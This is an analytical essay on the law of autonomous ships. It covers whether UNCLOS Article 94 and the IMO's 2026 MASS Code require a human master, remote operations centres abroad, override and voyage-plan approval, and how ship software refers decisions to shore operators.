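The Belgian association based its reply, which CMI (2018) published, on a 1972 statute on the safety of vessels. It explained that under this statute a master is "any person charged with the control of a vessel", anyone who in fact controls it, or anyone who stands in for either. The association translated the Dutch word *leiding* as "control", but *leiding* also means leadership or direction, so it is closer to command than the English suggests.

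Australian law defines the master as "the person who has command or charge of the vessel", excluding a pilot. This wording appears in both the Navigation Act 2012, which covers ships on overseas voyages, and the law on domestic commercial vessels. The Maritime Law Association of Australia and New Zealand (MLAANZ) quoted the definition in its reply, *CMI International Working Group Unmanned Ships*.

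The Maltese association relied on crewing rules instead of a definition. In its reply, published in CMI (2018), it explained that Malta issues each ship a certificate stating the minimum number of officers, and that a ship cannot meet the crewing rules unless its master is on board.

| Reply | Remote controller | Programmer | Person responsible on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Possible in principle, with a sea-going master's certificates | Hard to see as master | No |
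| Australia | Arguable | No | No |
| Malta | No | No | No |

Even the more favourable answers had complications. Belgian law at the time also required the master to be on board when the ship entered or left port, so the container ship's master would have had to travel to the ship twice on every voyage. Australian law defines crew as people working "on board the vessel", so a remote controller might be the master of an Australian ship, but remote colleagues could not be its crew. In the UK, the Department for Transport has since consulted on a separate definition for the master of an autonomous ship.

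The replies agree that a programmer or a person named on paper is not a master. The Belgian association reasoned in its reply to CMI that being responsible is different from being in control, and warned against appointing a master merely as a scapegoat.

This agreement does not settle whether software could be a master, because all three of CMI's candidates were people. The list also omitted the person who now matters most, a supervisor ashore who watches the ship make its own decisions and can override them. This supervisor does more than someone named on paper but does not continuously control the ship.

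The Belgian definition could include such a supervisor. It covers anyone charged with control as well as anyone exercising it, so a master with real authority over the ship would remain its master while the software steered. In the Australian answer, MLAANZ excluded the programmer because "active control and decision-making capacity" belong to the artificial intelligence. Taken literally, this would also exclude the supervisor, and the container ship would lose its master every time it reached open water. That cannot be right, because an ordinary ship would then lose its master whenever an officer took the watch. A better reason for excluding the programmer is that, once the ship has sailed, he or she has no authority over it and no way to change what it does.

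MLAANZ was also unsure whether a ship with no human supervision would legally be a vessel. Under Australian law, a vessel must be used, or capable of being used, in navigation. In a 1992 English case about a jet ski, the court described navigation as planned or ordered movement from one place to another. MLAANZ thought an autonomous craft might qualify if its software could exercise judgement much as a human navigator does. Oddly, this means that the better the software navigates, the more clearly the craft is a ship, which must have a master.

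### The dispute over ships without a master

Some lawyers hold that a human must keep overall command at every degree of autonomy. IMO made a similar assumption in its 2021 scoping exercise. Halog and Margat report in *Exercising Flag State Jurisdiction over Land-Based Remote Operation Centres* (2025) that IMO expected even a degree-four ship to be in constant contact with a remote operations centre that supervised it. They agree, and add that a qualified seafarer should always be able to take control. They cite Yoo and Shan, who wrote in 2019 that operators would still need a way to override the ship in an emergency.

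One argument for this view is that software is unpredictable, so somebody must be able to use professional judgement when safety is at stake. This is a good reason to have a capable person on call, but only if that person would do better than the software in an emergency. Whether they would is a factual question that can't be answered by interpreting a treaty.

Another argument for requiring a human master is that somebody must be answerable. For compensation, at least, that person need not be a master. The Belgian association told CMI that if a navigation system malfunctioned and caused a collision, the shipowner would in all likelihood be fully liable, barring an event that the law treats as beyond anyone's control. The owner could then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. It is harder to do without a person whom a coastguard can order to stop the ship, and who can be at fault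 for refusing. The owner could appoint an employee to take such orders, but an employee with the power to obey them would be something close to a master.

Other lawyers interpret the treaty by function, so what matters to them is that qualified people have effective control, wherever they sit. Yoo and Shan treat the ship and its control centre as one "comprehensive system". Ringbom and Parlov, both writing in 2025, understand "crew" broadly enough to include people ashore, according to Halog and Margat, who call this the dominant opinion. In support of this reading, the Belgian association told CMI that the drafters of Article 94 required a crew because, at the time, only people on board could keep a ship safe. An unmanned ship is hard to reconcile with the article's words, but it fits the article's purpose if someone can show that it is at least as safe as a manned one.

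This is a convincing argument for moving the master ashore, but a weaker one for having no master. The Belgian association came close to arguing for no master when CMI asked about good seamanship on a ship with no human supervision. It answered that such a ship achieves the goal of the collision rules if it navigates as safely as a manned one. But it could hardly see a programmer as the master. Together, its answers allow for a ship that satisfies good seamanship with nobody in charge, which Article 94 does not permit. A treaty's purpose can help decide what "in the charge of" means, but it cannot remove the word "master". The functional argument also depends on proof that the ship is as safe as a manned one, and few sea trials so far have produced the figures needed to prove this.

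A third group thinks that ships without human supervision are unlawful or need new law. MLAANZ considered it unlikely that a wholly autonomous ship would satisfy Article 94. The Maltese association told CMI that operating any ship with nobody aboard would probably be contrary to good seamanship, however safe its control system. Halog suggests amending Article 94 to read "master or remote operator", or waiting for the accepted meaning of "master" to change. His amendment would cover operators ashore but not ships that nobody supervises.

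Stępień (2024), in *Navigating New Waters*, concluded that existing regulations prevented autonomous and unmanned ships from operating worldwide. IMO has since adopted the Code, but the Code does not change UNCLOS.

All three associations thought that IMO could resolve any conflict with Article 94 by using the article's fifth paragraph, on generally accepted regulations. The Maltese association, which had given the strictest answers about its own law, told CMI that this could work, particularly if IMO's members widely supported it.

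The idea has limits because the fifth paragraph governs how a State carries out the duties in the fourth. IMO can therefore specify what qualifications a master needs and, probably, where the master may be located, but abolishing the master would use one paragraph to cancel part of another. Besides, a voluntary code in effect for only a few months is not yet "generally accepted". By keeping a human master in the Code, IMO avoided having to decide whether it could abolish the role.

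On balance, Article 94 seems to require a human who is in charge but not necessarily aboard. An unsupervised ship would breach it, but a supervised ship could comply, provided that the supervisor is really in charge.

### When the ship's conduct is the State's

Some scholars have a further reason for insisting on a human master. If an autonomous ship's conduct breaches international law, another State that wants to hold the flag State responsible must first show that the conduct was legally the flag State's own, a requirement lawyers call attribution.

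The rules on attribution are in a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. They are not a treaty, but many of them are binding as customary law. In general, a State does not answer for what private people do. There are exceptions for the following:

- **State organs (Article 4):** The master of a government-operated ship normally counts as part of the State, so the master's conduct is the State's.
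- **Governmental authority (Article 5):** A private master's conduct counts if the State's law gives the master a governmental power and the master is using it.
- **Instruction or control (Article 8):** A private master's conduct also counts if the State ordered it or controlled it closely enough. In its *Nicaragua* and *Genocide* judgments, the International Court of Justice required effective control of the specific wrongful acts. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted overall control.

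The articles were written for the conduct of people and their organisations, and contain no rule for decisions made by software. If a human master is in command, a court can examine what the master ordered or failed to order. It makes little difference whether the master is ashore, because attribution depends on the master's relationship with the State rather than on where the master works.

The argument is sound but easy to exaggerate. Suppose a government sends out an unsupervised survey ship and it rams a fishing boat. The officials who sent it are organs of the State, so their decision to send it out unsupervised is conduct on which a victim's government could base a claim. A master would make it easier to identify what went wrong during the voyage, but a victim's government could attribute conduct to the State without one.

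The conduct of privately owned ships, which are most of the merchant fleet, usually can't be attributed to the flag State, even with a master on the bridge. The flag State is more likely to be responsible for failing to supervise the ship. In a 2015 advisory opinion on illegal fishing, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that a flag State's laws must include ways to monitor and secure compliance. A State that registered the container ship without checking that anyone was in charge of it would breach its duty under Article 94, even if the ship never had a collision.

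### A control centre in another country

That duty is harder to perform if the people in charge work abroad. Suppose the container ship is registered in one country and its remote operations centre is in another. The flag State is responsible for the ship, but the host State governs the building and everyone in it.

Halog and Margat argue that the flag State's jurisdiction under UNCLOS does not extend to a control centre on land. Article 94 is in the part of the treaty on the high seas, which Article 86 limits to certain areas of sea. Other articles extend some of that part's rules to waters nearer the coast, but none extends them to land. Halog and Margat add that a building is not a ship, and that "crew" in a maritime treaty means people at sea.

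The argument about land seems too broad, because it would also rule out work that Article 94 itself requires. A flag State must keep a register of ships and hold inquiries into serious accidents, which officials do in offices. Article 86 is better understood as describing where the ship is, not where the State or the master must be.

Some case law also supports including the operators. In the *M/V "Saiga" (No. 2)* case of 1999, the Law of the Sea Tribunal treated a ship as a unit linked to its flag State, together with "every person involved or interested in its operations". Halog and Margat object that the judges did not have autonomous ships in mind and were dealing with people and cargo physically connected to the ship. Their caution is fair, but a remote operator is more involved in a ship's operation than most people who have sailed on one, and the tribunal's wording does not depend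 on location.

Halog and Margat's case is stronger on enforcement. A State can often make rules for people abroad, but it cannot enforce them on another State's territory without permission. The Permanent Court of International Justice established this in the *Lotus* case of 1927. The flag State may therefore require operators abroad to be qualified and rested, but its inspectors cannot check if the host State keeps them out. Halog and Margat conclude that the flag State would lack the effective control that Article 94 requires, and that it would not be permitted to register a ship run from abroad.

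Many ships seldom or never visit the country where they are registered, and private inspection bodies survey them elsewhere on its behalf. Halog and Margat therefore seem to overstate the difference when they contrast the fixed control centre with a conventional ship, which they say can usually return to its flag State for inspection. They report that when CMI surveyed 12 States in 2025, some saw no legal or practical obstacle to a foreign control centre, while others expected trouble with definitions, conflicting laws and enforcement. One State warned that the proposed arrangements would reduce the flag State's duties to "notional rather than actual control".

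States have several ways to reduce the problem:

- The flag State and the host State could agree in advance that the flag State's inspectors may enter the centre. The host could still break the agreement, and the flag State would then have a legal claim but no immediate access.
- The host State could inspect the centre on the flag State's behalf. It is better placed to do so, but Article 94 gives it no duty to act for a ship under another flag. Ringbom expects that, if foreign centres become common, they will further weaken the role of the flag State.
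- IMO could extend its existing system for shipping companies, in which another government or a recognised inspection body can certify a company based abroad. IMO's Legal Committee gave this general support in 2024. Halog and Margat reply that the present system covers a company's management, whereas a control centre may be steering the ship.

The flag State could also use its power over the ship by making access to the centre a condition of registration and withdrawing the ship's safety certificate if the centre refused an inspection. Port authorities elsewhere could then detain the ship when it arrived. This gives the operator a strong reason to cooperate, but it would not help a ship already at sea if, for example, attackers seized the centre. To guard against this, the flag State could require a second centre on its own territory, with a qualified master on call and the equipment to take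 over the ship.

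## What does the IMO's 2026 Code require of the master?

Under the MASS Code, every ship needs a human master, who may be ashore. This is the position that Article 94 seems to require. The Code also covers matters the treaty leaves open, such as what the master should be able to check, what the master approves and how one master hands over to another. The master approves the route but not the ship's manoeuvres around other traffic.

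### Status and scope

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code as resolution MSC.595(111). In the resolution, IMO "invites" governments to give effect to the Code from 1 July 2026. The Code is voluntary, and most of its provisions state what "should" happen, but a flag State that ignores them may still breach Article 94. A flag State can make the Code binding on its own ships through national law or as a condition of registration.

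Paragraph 2.1 limits the Code to cargo ships under the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety. Broadly, these are larger ships on international voyages. The Code does not cover warships, other government ships on non-commercial service or high-speed cargo craft. If both of the container ship's ports were in the same country, the Code would not apply to it directly, although a government could choose to follow it.

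The Code's provisions on the master are in Parts II and III. Part II, which sets out who the master is and what human oversight involves, applies to every ship that uses the Code. Part III includes the chapter on navigation, which covers approval of the voyage plan and the means of override. A flag State may agree to waive a chapter of Part III, depending on the ship's functions. Waiving the navigation chapter is sensible for a ship whose officers navigate it in the usual way, but would be hard to justify for one that navigates itself.

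### The timetable

The Code will stay voluntary for "at least two years", according to the IMO's announcement of its adoption (IMO, 2026). MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* gives 2028 as the year for developing the mandatory version and considering a new SOLAS chapter to make it binding. Adoption is planned for 2030 and entry into force for 2032.

IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) records that several delegations called these dates unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group on autonomous ships conceded that 2032 was ambitious. It kept 2030 as the target for adoption but accepted that the Committee might have to revisit that date.

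Before then, IMO plans a trial called the experience-building phase, in which governments and companies report how the voluntary Code works in practice. The Committee agreed to the trial in May 2026, but the working group ran out of time to discuss how it would run, so it still has no agreed framework. The Committee's next session is due to run from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026).

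The Committee has drafted instructions for a working group at that session, which would design the framework, a reporting template and a data repository. The group would have several proposals to consider. Japan wants a standard feedback form, and South Korea suggests three stages modelled on an earlier trial phase for the treaty on ships' ballast water. One Sea, an industry association for autonomous shipping, wants standard data collection and strict deadlines. IMO also records that some delegations worried that reporting would become too burdensome. Even a short form could usefully record how often the master intervened, how much warning the master had, and whether the intervention helped.

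### Who the master is and where

The Code's central rule, in paragraph 8.7.3, is that a human master should be responsible for the ship in every mode of operation and have "the means to intervene when necessary". Software may perform or supervise a function, but it cannot be the master. Paragraph 14.2.1.10 adds that the master is responsible for the ship's safe operation at all times.

These paragraphs deal with responsibility and, in outline, with practical power. Authority comes up in paragraph 11.2.3.5, where IMO asks companies to consider "the principle of the overriding authority of the master" when they write their safety procedures. This wording is weak, since the principle is just one item on a list that also includes interface design and emotional pressure. Yet a master ashore may need this authority over the company more than a master at sea does, because the manager who wants the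 ship in port by morning may work in the same building. Section 11.3 also allows a separate company to manage the ROC, so the master might work for a contractor rather than for the company that operates the ship.

Paragraph 14.2.1.11 allows the master to be on board or at a remote operations centre. Under the next paragraph, the master should be on board if there are "crew or persons on board", though a remote operator may still steer the ship.

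Taken literally, "persons" would include a technician who boards for an afternoon to repair a radar, or a pilot who boards outside the port. It would even include people the ship had rescued, although elsewhere in the Code IMO expects them to communicate with the ROC. IMO can hardly have meant that the master must go out to the ship in each of these cases. Flag States will probably have to read the word more narrowly, perhaps as people who work or travel on the ship during the voyage. The rule's purpose of keeping people on board safe helps them somewhat with the rescue case but less with the technician.

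### Handing over command

Paragraph 14.2.1.13 allows several masters to be responsible for a ship in turn during one voyage, but paragraph 14.2.1.14 allows only one at a time. A master ashore could therefore go home after an eight-hour shift and leave a colleague in command, which an ordinary master in mid-ocean cannot do.

IMO uses "command" for the master's position only in paragraph 14.2.1.15, which covers transfers of command to an ROC, within an ROC or between two ROCs. The new master should have enough time, resources and procedures to establish situational awareness. In the Code, this means perceiving the surroundings and the state of the ship's systems, understanding what they mean and projecting what will happen next. The new master should also be "fully familiar" with the ship and the ROC before taking responsibility.

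The paragraph does not mention a transfer from an ROC to a master who boards the ship. Such transfers would be routine under a rule like Belgium's on entering and leaving port. A boarding master needs at least as much time to take over, so a company would be wise to apply the same standard to these transfers.

Control may move separately from command. A remote operator could pass the steering to another desk while the same master stayed in command. Under paragraph 18.2.5, only one location should be able to exercise control at a time, both the ship and the ROC should clearly show which location has control, and the ship should stay under control throughout the transfer.

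The two sets of rules work badly together in an emergency. Suppose a fire forces everyone out of the first ROC. Paragraph 18.2.5 calls for a safe transfer of operation even then, so operators at a second centre might have control of the ship within moments. But a master at the second centre should not take responsibility before becoming fully familiar with the ship. Until then, the first master remains responsible for a ship that he or she can neither see nor steer. A standby master who had followed the voyage from the second centre could take over much sooner, but the Code does not specifically call for one.

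### Understanding, checking and overriding

In paragraph 8.7.1, IMO says that people responsible for managing the ship's operation should be able to understand and interpret the information the system provides. They should also be able to supervise the system and verify the decisions it initiates, "as appropriate", and to intervene or override it if required.

The paragraph applies to "onboard crew and remote operators". The Code's definition of onboard crew includes a master on board, but it is less clear whether a master ashore is a remote operator. A remote operator's job is to "operate some or all of the functions" from an ROC, and a master who only supervises might not operate any. The training rules refer to remote operators "at any level of responsibility", which suggests that IMO meant to include the master. Excluding the master would also be odd, because the person responsible for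 the ship would be the only one with no right to understand its outputs. But the Code does not define "master", so the point remains unsettled.

Paragraph 8.7.2 says that operating a ship without any human interaction "has limitations", and concludes that the people in charge should always be able and prepared to take over an autonomous function "without risk to the outcome of the task". Under paragraph 8.7.4, they should have ample time and sufficient information to do so. Taken at face value, these paragraphs leave little room for a supervisor who does other work until an alert sounds.

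Section 10.7 turns the same aims into instructions for the people who design the software:

- It should give operators accurate, timely and unambiguous information.
- It should let them verify its behaviour at any time during operations.
- It should let them take control, or adjust what it is doing, quickly enough to minimise risk.
- It should let them give timely input and direction, and should confirm it where necessary.

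The third instruction allows for adjusting the system, which is less drastic than overriding it. In the Code, overriding a system means taking control of it, so a remote operator who overrides collision avoidance must then avoid the collision. Adjusting the system could mean telling it to leave more room and letting it work out a new turn. An operator who has only just looked at the screen may do better with this option because it does not require steering.

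Under Section 16.5, the means of overriding the navigation system should be simple to use, independent of that system, and able to give control immediately. It should be independent because frozen software may not respond to a command to release control. A separate circuit on board solves that problem, although a person ashore still needs a working link to reach it.

"Ample time" and "immediately" are compatible because the first applies to the person and the second to the equipment. An override switch can work at once after the person pressing it has had ten minutes to study the traffic. Ensuring that the person gets those ten minutes is harder, because the override gives control of the ship but doesn't warn anyone that they need to take it.

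### The route needs approval

The navigation chapter is more specific about what the master decides. The table lists the main decisions.

| Decision | The master's part | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Using a voyage plan that someone has given the ship | Verifies and approves it | 16.4.1.1 |
| Changing that plan | Approves the change | 16.4.1.1 |
| Using a plan that the ship has drawn up | Receives it in a form that allows approval | 16.4.1.2 |
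| Departing from the plan because of circumstances | Receives an alert | 16.4.4 |
| Altering course or speed to avoid a collision | None specified | 16.4.3 |

A voyage plan sets out the ship's intended route from berth to berth, with its turning points and the hazards along the way. The navigation system should be unable to use or modify a plan it receives until the master has approved it and verified that it is correct. IMO says this "should not be possible" without approval, so the software itself has to block it, and a company could not comply merely by telling the master to check each plan.

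For a plan that the ship draws up itself, IMO asks only that it appear in a form that "allows the master to approve the plan". It does not repeat that the ship must be unable to sail without approval, so the wording is looser where the software does more of the work. IMO probably intended the same rule for both kinds of plan, since there is little reason to ask the master to approve a plan if the ship can leave anyway. A flag State could remove the doubt by requiring, for both, that the ship be unable to sail without the master's approval.

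### The manoeuvres do not

Paragraph 16.4.3, on avoiding collisions and groundings, does not mention the master at all. Its standards, such as timeliness, concern only the manoeuvre itself.

Under paragraph 16.4.4, the ship should follow its route within "predefined limits of allowable deviation" and alert the master if it has to deviate from the voyage plan. The master might therefore still hear about a manoeuvre, but it is unclear whether a turn to avoid another ship counts as a deviation if the ship stays within those limits.

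If every such turn requires an alert, the master will receive many. If the 107 avoidance manoeuvres on the *Suzaku*'s outward leg were spread over about 20 hours, half the length of the trial, its master would have received an alert about every eleven minutes. A master with three such ships would have received one about every four minutes. Elsewhere in the Code, the IMO asks designers to minimise the number of alerts, which favours the view that a turn within the limits needs none.

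On that view, the width of the permitted corridor determines when the master is alerted. In the crossing encounter, the container ship turns 30° to starboard at 12 knots, so it moves away from its northward route at 6 knots. It is half a mile off the route after five minutes and 1.67 miles off when the two ships are closest. With a half-mile limit, the master is alerted early in the manoeuvre, or before it if the software predicts the deviation, but with a two-mile limit the whole encounter may pass without an alert. The Code does not say who chooses the limit. If it is part of the voyage plan, the master approves it along with the route, and should probably check it as carefully as the turning points.

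### Autonomy without approval

Manoeuvres need no approval step because, in paragraph 4.2, IMO reserves the word "autonomous" for systems that can decide without human intervention. If somebody had to approve each turn, the ship's collision avoidance would no longer be autonomous in this sense, because the software would be advising the person who made the decision.

A new voyage plan takes effect only when the master approves it, whereas an avoiding manoeuvre goes ahead unless somebody stops it. The master can therefore only interrupt the manoeuvre, and to do that must notice it in time and have a reason to object.

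There are good reasons for this arrangement. Masters of ordinary ships also approve the voyage plan and let the officer of the watch avoid other ships without asking them first. Waiting for approval can be dangerous because a later turn leaves less room between the ships. A master who had to approve a manoeuvre every eleven minutes might also start approving them without checking them.

But the comparison with an officer of the watch is incomplete, because the Code gives the master no specific role in choosing the settings that replace standing orders. The party seeking approval for the ship submits the concept of operations, and the flag State's authority assesses it. Under paragraph 9.12.2, remote operators should take part in validating the systems, where they can find faults but not give orders.

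A flag State could fill this gap without changing the Code. Paragraph 6.4.1 allows it to impose operating conditions, so it could require the master to set the minimum passing distance for each voyage, within a range that engineers have tested. The ship would still choose its own manoeuvres within that limit. This would add more to the master's command than an approval button would, because the master could decide carefully, before any traffic appeared.

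The phrase "as appropriate" in paragraph 8.7.1 also leaves flag States some choice. Verifying a decision could mean checking it before the ship acts, watching while the ship carries it out or reading the log the next day. Checking beforehand is safest when there is time, such as for a slow detour around a fishing fleet. For a sudden turn, an operator can realistically only watch. Reading the log may help to improve the software, but it comes too late to change the manoeuvre. An owner who relied on logs alone could still claim to verify every decision.

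### How many ships can one master have?

The Code sets no numerical limit on how many ships one master can have. Its rule of one master at a time restricts only how many masters a ship can have. Several other provisions affect the number of ships, though, and they probably make it smaller than some companies would like.

Paragraph 5.9.4 is the most relevant provision. Each ship needs a minimum safe manning document, in which the flag State lists the people needed to operate it safely. An ROC that operates several ships should have one such document for each ship. It should also have a "MASS ROC Master Plan" for keeping watch and doing other tasks across the fleet. "Master" here means "overall" and doesn't refer to a ship's master. Every flag State that has issued one of the manning documents should approve the plan.

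An ROC that runs six ships under three flags would have six manning documents and one plan approved by all three flag States. Each manning document might call for a master, but IMO does not say that the masters must be six different people. If one person were master of all six ships, a flag State would discover this from the shared plan. The strictest of the three could then withhold its approval until the ROC added more masters.

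A flag State that wanted to object would have several grounds:

- Manning should allow for fatigue and hours of rest, and for emergencies as well as normal operation.
- The summary of who does which task, which the owner submits for approval, should make it possible to evaluate each operator's expected workload.
- The ROC's certificate comes with a record of its limitations, which may include human ones. An authority could write a maximum number of ships per master there.
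- Since the master should be on board if anyone else is, nobody can properly be master of two ships that both carry people.

The strictest limit on how many ships one master can command may come from paragraph 13.4.3. When an emergency alarm goes off, "dedicated human operators, including the master" should be able to take control of the ship until the emergency is over. A master with six ships can do this for one of them. The other five still need a master who is responsible and able to intervene, so either the same master divides his or her attention or somebody else takes command. But under paragraph 14.2.1.15, a new master must first have time to become fully familiar with a ship, and in this case would need to do so for five ships at once.

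If the six ships run the same software or use the same satellite link, one fault could also cause emergencies on all of them. The IMO partly allows for this by classifying abnormal situations that concern more than one ship as alarms, its most serious ordinary category of alert, but it does not say how many masters should be available to respond.

None of this forbids one master from having several ships. A company could comply by keeping standby masters who already know the fleet. This would save less money than using a single master for six ships, but on quiet routes it could still require fewer people than six full crews. A company that proposed one master for many ships with no standby would struggle to reconcile its plan with these paragraphs.

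### What governments disputed

Governments generally agreed that the Code should keep a human master. According to IMO, their disagreements in May 2026 were mostly about what should follow from that.

One State wanted the Code to be consistent with UNCLOS on the responsibilities of the flag State and the master. It also wanted the preamble to stress liability, possibly including strict liability for the more autonomous ships. Under strict liability, a victim can claim compensation without proving fault, which would have eased the pressure to blame a master who had little chance to prevent an accident. The adopted preamble refers to UNCLOS but not to liability. The same State reiterated its right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters. Until the Code is mandatory, a master ashore who satisfies the flag State may therefore not satisfy the country whose port the ship is due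 to enter.

Another dispute was over whether an ROC can count as part of the bridge. The 1978 STCW convention on seafarers' training, certification and watchkeeping requires the officer of the watch to be physically on the bridge or in a "directly associated location", such as the chartroom. One delegation argued that there was too little experience of ROCs to treat them as such a location, and that the new text should not alter existing mandatory requirements. But the working group kept paragraph 14.1.3, which allows a flag State to treat an ROC as directly associated with the bridge.

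The objection seems legally right. A voluntary code cannot amend a binding convention, and a control room hundreds of miles away is not much like a chartroom. But without some such reading, a ship with no one aboard could not have a lawful watch. IMO has left each flag State to decide, and other governments may dispute that State's decision.

The Committee also considered whether to regulate the delegation of the master's tasks, which a working group had discussed between sessions in the autumn of 2025. The Committee agreed that separate provisions were unnecessary "at this stage". The Code therefore does not specify whether a master may, for example, let a remote operator approve a change to the voyage plan. A ban on delegation would have been strange, because ordinary masters delegate a great deal. But some limit would be useful here, because approving the plan is the clearest decision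 that the Code reserves for the master. A master who delegated it could remain responsible for a voyage without having decided anything about it.

The Committee also postponed to the trial phase Saudi Arabia's proposal for provisions on how humans and automation interact. It agreed to develop training rules in three steps: general provisions now, guidance during the trial phase and mandatory standards later. For the moment, a remote operator needs qualifications at least equal to those in STCW and extra training in remote operations. Under paragraph 14.5.1, a flag State may count experience in an ROC as equivalent to time at sea when it renews a certificate, so a master could keep a certificate for years without going to sea. The Cook Islands complained that the draft gave too little weight to the human element, and asked what would happen to the many seafarers who may need other work.

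Industry bodies said less about the master. The classification societies, which inspect ships against technical standards, submitted detailed comments on the certificates through their international association. One Sea focused on the trial phase and on identifying barriers to new technology. But some delegations asked for the trial phase to examine the roles and responsibilities of the master and the ROC, so governments may reopen these questions before the Code becomes mandatory.

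## What happens when the ship refers a decision to shore?

Under the Code, the ship may choose its own manoeuvres, so a person ashore often learns of a difficulty only when the ship sends a message about it. In this message, called a referral, the software passes on a decision, requests approval for a manoeuvre or requests that somebody take over. The master's practical power depends largely on how early the referral arrives and what the ship does until somebody answers.

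### One referral from start to finish

In the crossing encounter, the two ships are 6 miles apart, and the container ship would normally turn 30° to starboard to pass behind the other. This time, the radar shows several faint echoes in the water where the turn would take the ship. They could be small fishing boats or only waves, and the cameras cannot show which at that range. The planner has an instruction to keep the ship out of water containing objects that it cannot classify, so it refers the decision to shore.

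At the remote operations centre, an audible alert directs the remote operator to the collision-avoidance screen. Under Section 13.3 of the Code, colleagues may see the alert, but only the operator in charge of the task should be able to acknowledge or silence it, and the master should receive alerts at all times. IMO also recommends a single alert for each situation where practicable, so the operator should not have to deal with separate alerts for the crossing ship, the faint echoes and the blocked turn.

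The alert should contain enough information for the operator to understand the consequences and decide what to do, but the Code doesn't list what to include. *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* (Porathe, 2023) describes a screen for an operator who was thinking about something else a moment ago. An icon shows the other ship as it would look from the bridge. The screen also shows, next to the icon, the weather, the software's analysis, the manoeuvre it proposes and some alternatives that the operator can click on. A shrinking pie chart shows how much time is left before the ship acts by itself.

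The operator compares the tracks with the radar picture, looks at the camera images and listens to the radio. The operator can also call the officer on the crossing ship and ask what is out there. Suppose the officer reports five boats with their nets out. Four minutes after the referral, the operator rejects the turn and orders the ship to slow to 6 knots. If the ship could slow instantly, the other ship would cross ahead and pass about 1.5 miles away.

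Porathe favours orders that set a speed, a heading or a new route, because operators who rarely handle a ship may lose the skill to steer one by hand. The software should check the order against the latest positions before carrying it out, because the operator was looking at a slightly older picture. The software then confirms the order and, if the order was to slow down, the operator watches for the speed to drop.

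During those four minutes, the ship sailed another 0.8 miles. It could have slowed to 6 knots when it sent the referral, and the other ship would then have passed 1.9 miles away even if nobody on shore had answered. But the software would then have made the decision it was referring. Whatever the ship does while it waits is also a manoeuvre, and sometimes it affects the outcome more than the answer does.

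### Approval, veto and report

The engineer Thomas Sheridan devised a ten-level scale of automation that includes three ways to divide such a decision. Ørnulf Jan Rødseth, of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF Ocean, applied the scale to ships in a 2018 paper in the *Proceedings of the 1st International Conference on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*.

| Arrangement | If nobody answers | What the person can do |
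|---|---|---|
| Approval: the ship acts only if a person agrees | The ship carries on as before | Decide whether and when the manoeuvre happens |
| Veto: the ship announces a manoeuvre and makes it unless a person objects | The ship makes the manoeuvre | Stop or change it before it starts |
| Report: the ship acts and then informs a person | The ship has already acted | Override what remains of the manoeuvre, or change the settings for later ones |

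Even when the ship needs a person's approval, which appears to leave that person the most power, its designers have to put a time limit on the request and choose what the ship does when it runs out. An unapproved request in an office usually does no harm, but a ship that carries on as before may be heading for a collision. If the ship makes the manoeuvre it proposed once the time runs out, the person had only a veto. If it stops instead, an operator's absence from the desk has the same effect as an order to stop.

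A veto is more useful when the operator has more warning. An operator with thirty seconds can cancel a turn but cannot find out whether cancelling it is wise, whereas one with ten minutes can do much of what a master on the bridge would do. An operator who does not respond may agree with the manoeuvre or may be busy with another ship. An acknowledgement button helps a little because it shows that somebody has seen the message.

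A master who only receives a report of a decision cannot change that decision, but may be able to influence later ones. For example, after seeing three uncomfortably close passes in one morning, the master could increase the minimum passing distance, if the system allows it. This is probably enough for small, routine turns.

Porathe expects the ship normally to decide, tell the operator and act unless the operator intervenes, and thinks a mature system must work this way 99 per cent of the time. A veto seems the best default for avoiding collisions because it gives the operator some power before the manoeuvre starts without making the ship depend on an answer. The same ship could still require approval for its voyage plan and merely report minor turns.

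### When an officer must call the master

Ordinary ships have long had rules about referrals. The STCW Code, the detailed part of the STCW convention, lists the circumstances in which the officer of the watch must notify the master immediately (2010 revision, chapter *Standards regarding watchkeeping*, section A-VIII/2). The table gives the main ones, with the nearest check that software could make for each.

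| The officer must call if | What software could check |
|---|---|
| Visibility is poor or likely to become poor | A visibility sensor and the forecast |
| Traffic or another ship's movements cause concern | The number of ships nearby, their CPA and TCPA |
| The ship is hard to keep on course | The gap between the ordered and actual heading |
| Land or a navigation mark fails to appear on time, or appears unexpectedly | Camera and radar detections, compared with the chart |
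| The engines, steering or essential navigation equipment break down | Fault signals from the equipment |
| There is any other emergency, or the officer is "in any doubt" | No direct equivalent for doubt |

Software may do better than an officer on several of these. It can measure visibility every second, and embarrassment would not keep it from waking the master. Embarrassment is evidently a problem for officers, since another paragraph includes an instruction to watchkeepers to report their doubts "without any hesitation".

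Under paragraph 41, an officer who has called the master must still take immediate action for the safety of the ship where circumstances require it. By the same standard, software that refers a problem to shore should keep working on it while it waits. A ship that stopped avoiding traffic until it received approval would be doing less than the rules require of a newly qualified officer.

Under paragraph 23, an officer who is manoeuvring to avoid a hazard must finish before handing over the watch. The rule does not stop a master from taking over, but the reason behind it also applies to remote operators, because a newcomer does not yet know the plan or how the other ships have been reacting. A takeover request from the software is likely to come at this kind of moment. Porathe insists that the automation should never hand the ship to an unprepared operator.

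### What counts as doubt for software

An officer can be in doubt without knowing why, for example when a fishing boat's lights look odd or a ferry is later than usual. Software needs a measure that triggers a referral to shore when it crosses a set limit, and designers have a few to choose from.

A ship may refer a decision to shore when it reaches the edge of its operational design domain. In the Code, IMO expects each autonomous system to be able to detect whether it is within its domain, and gives the example of an alert when a critical system is about to leave it. This works well for conditions that the ship measures, such as wind speed or the number of vessels within six miles, but badly for conditions that nobody thought to measure. A regatta of small sailing boats may be within the limit on numbers and still be unlike anything in the software's tests.

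Low confidence could also trigger a referral. Image recognition software usually gives each label a score, such as 0.62 for "fishing vessel", and the designers can require a referral when the score is below 0.8. But the score's reliability depends on the data behind it, and a network can give a high score to a wrong label.

The choice of limit also involves a trade-off. In an invented example, only one of 1,000 encounters needs a person. The software has a 90 per cent chance of referring that one and wrongly refers 5 per cent of the rest, so the operator receives about 51 referrals, of which at most one matters. A stricter limit would reduce the false alarms but make the software more likely to miss the encounter that matters. Almost any realistic rates would give a similar pattern, because serious problems are rare.

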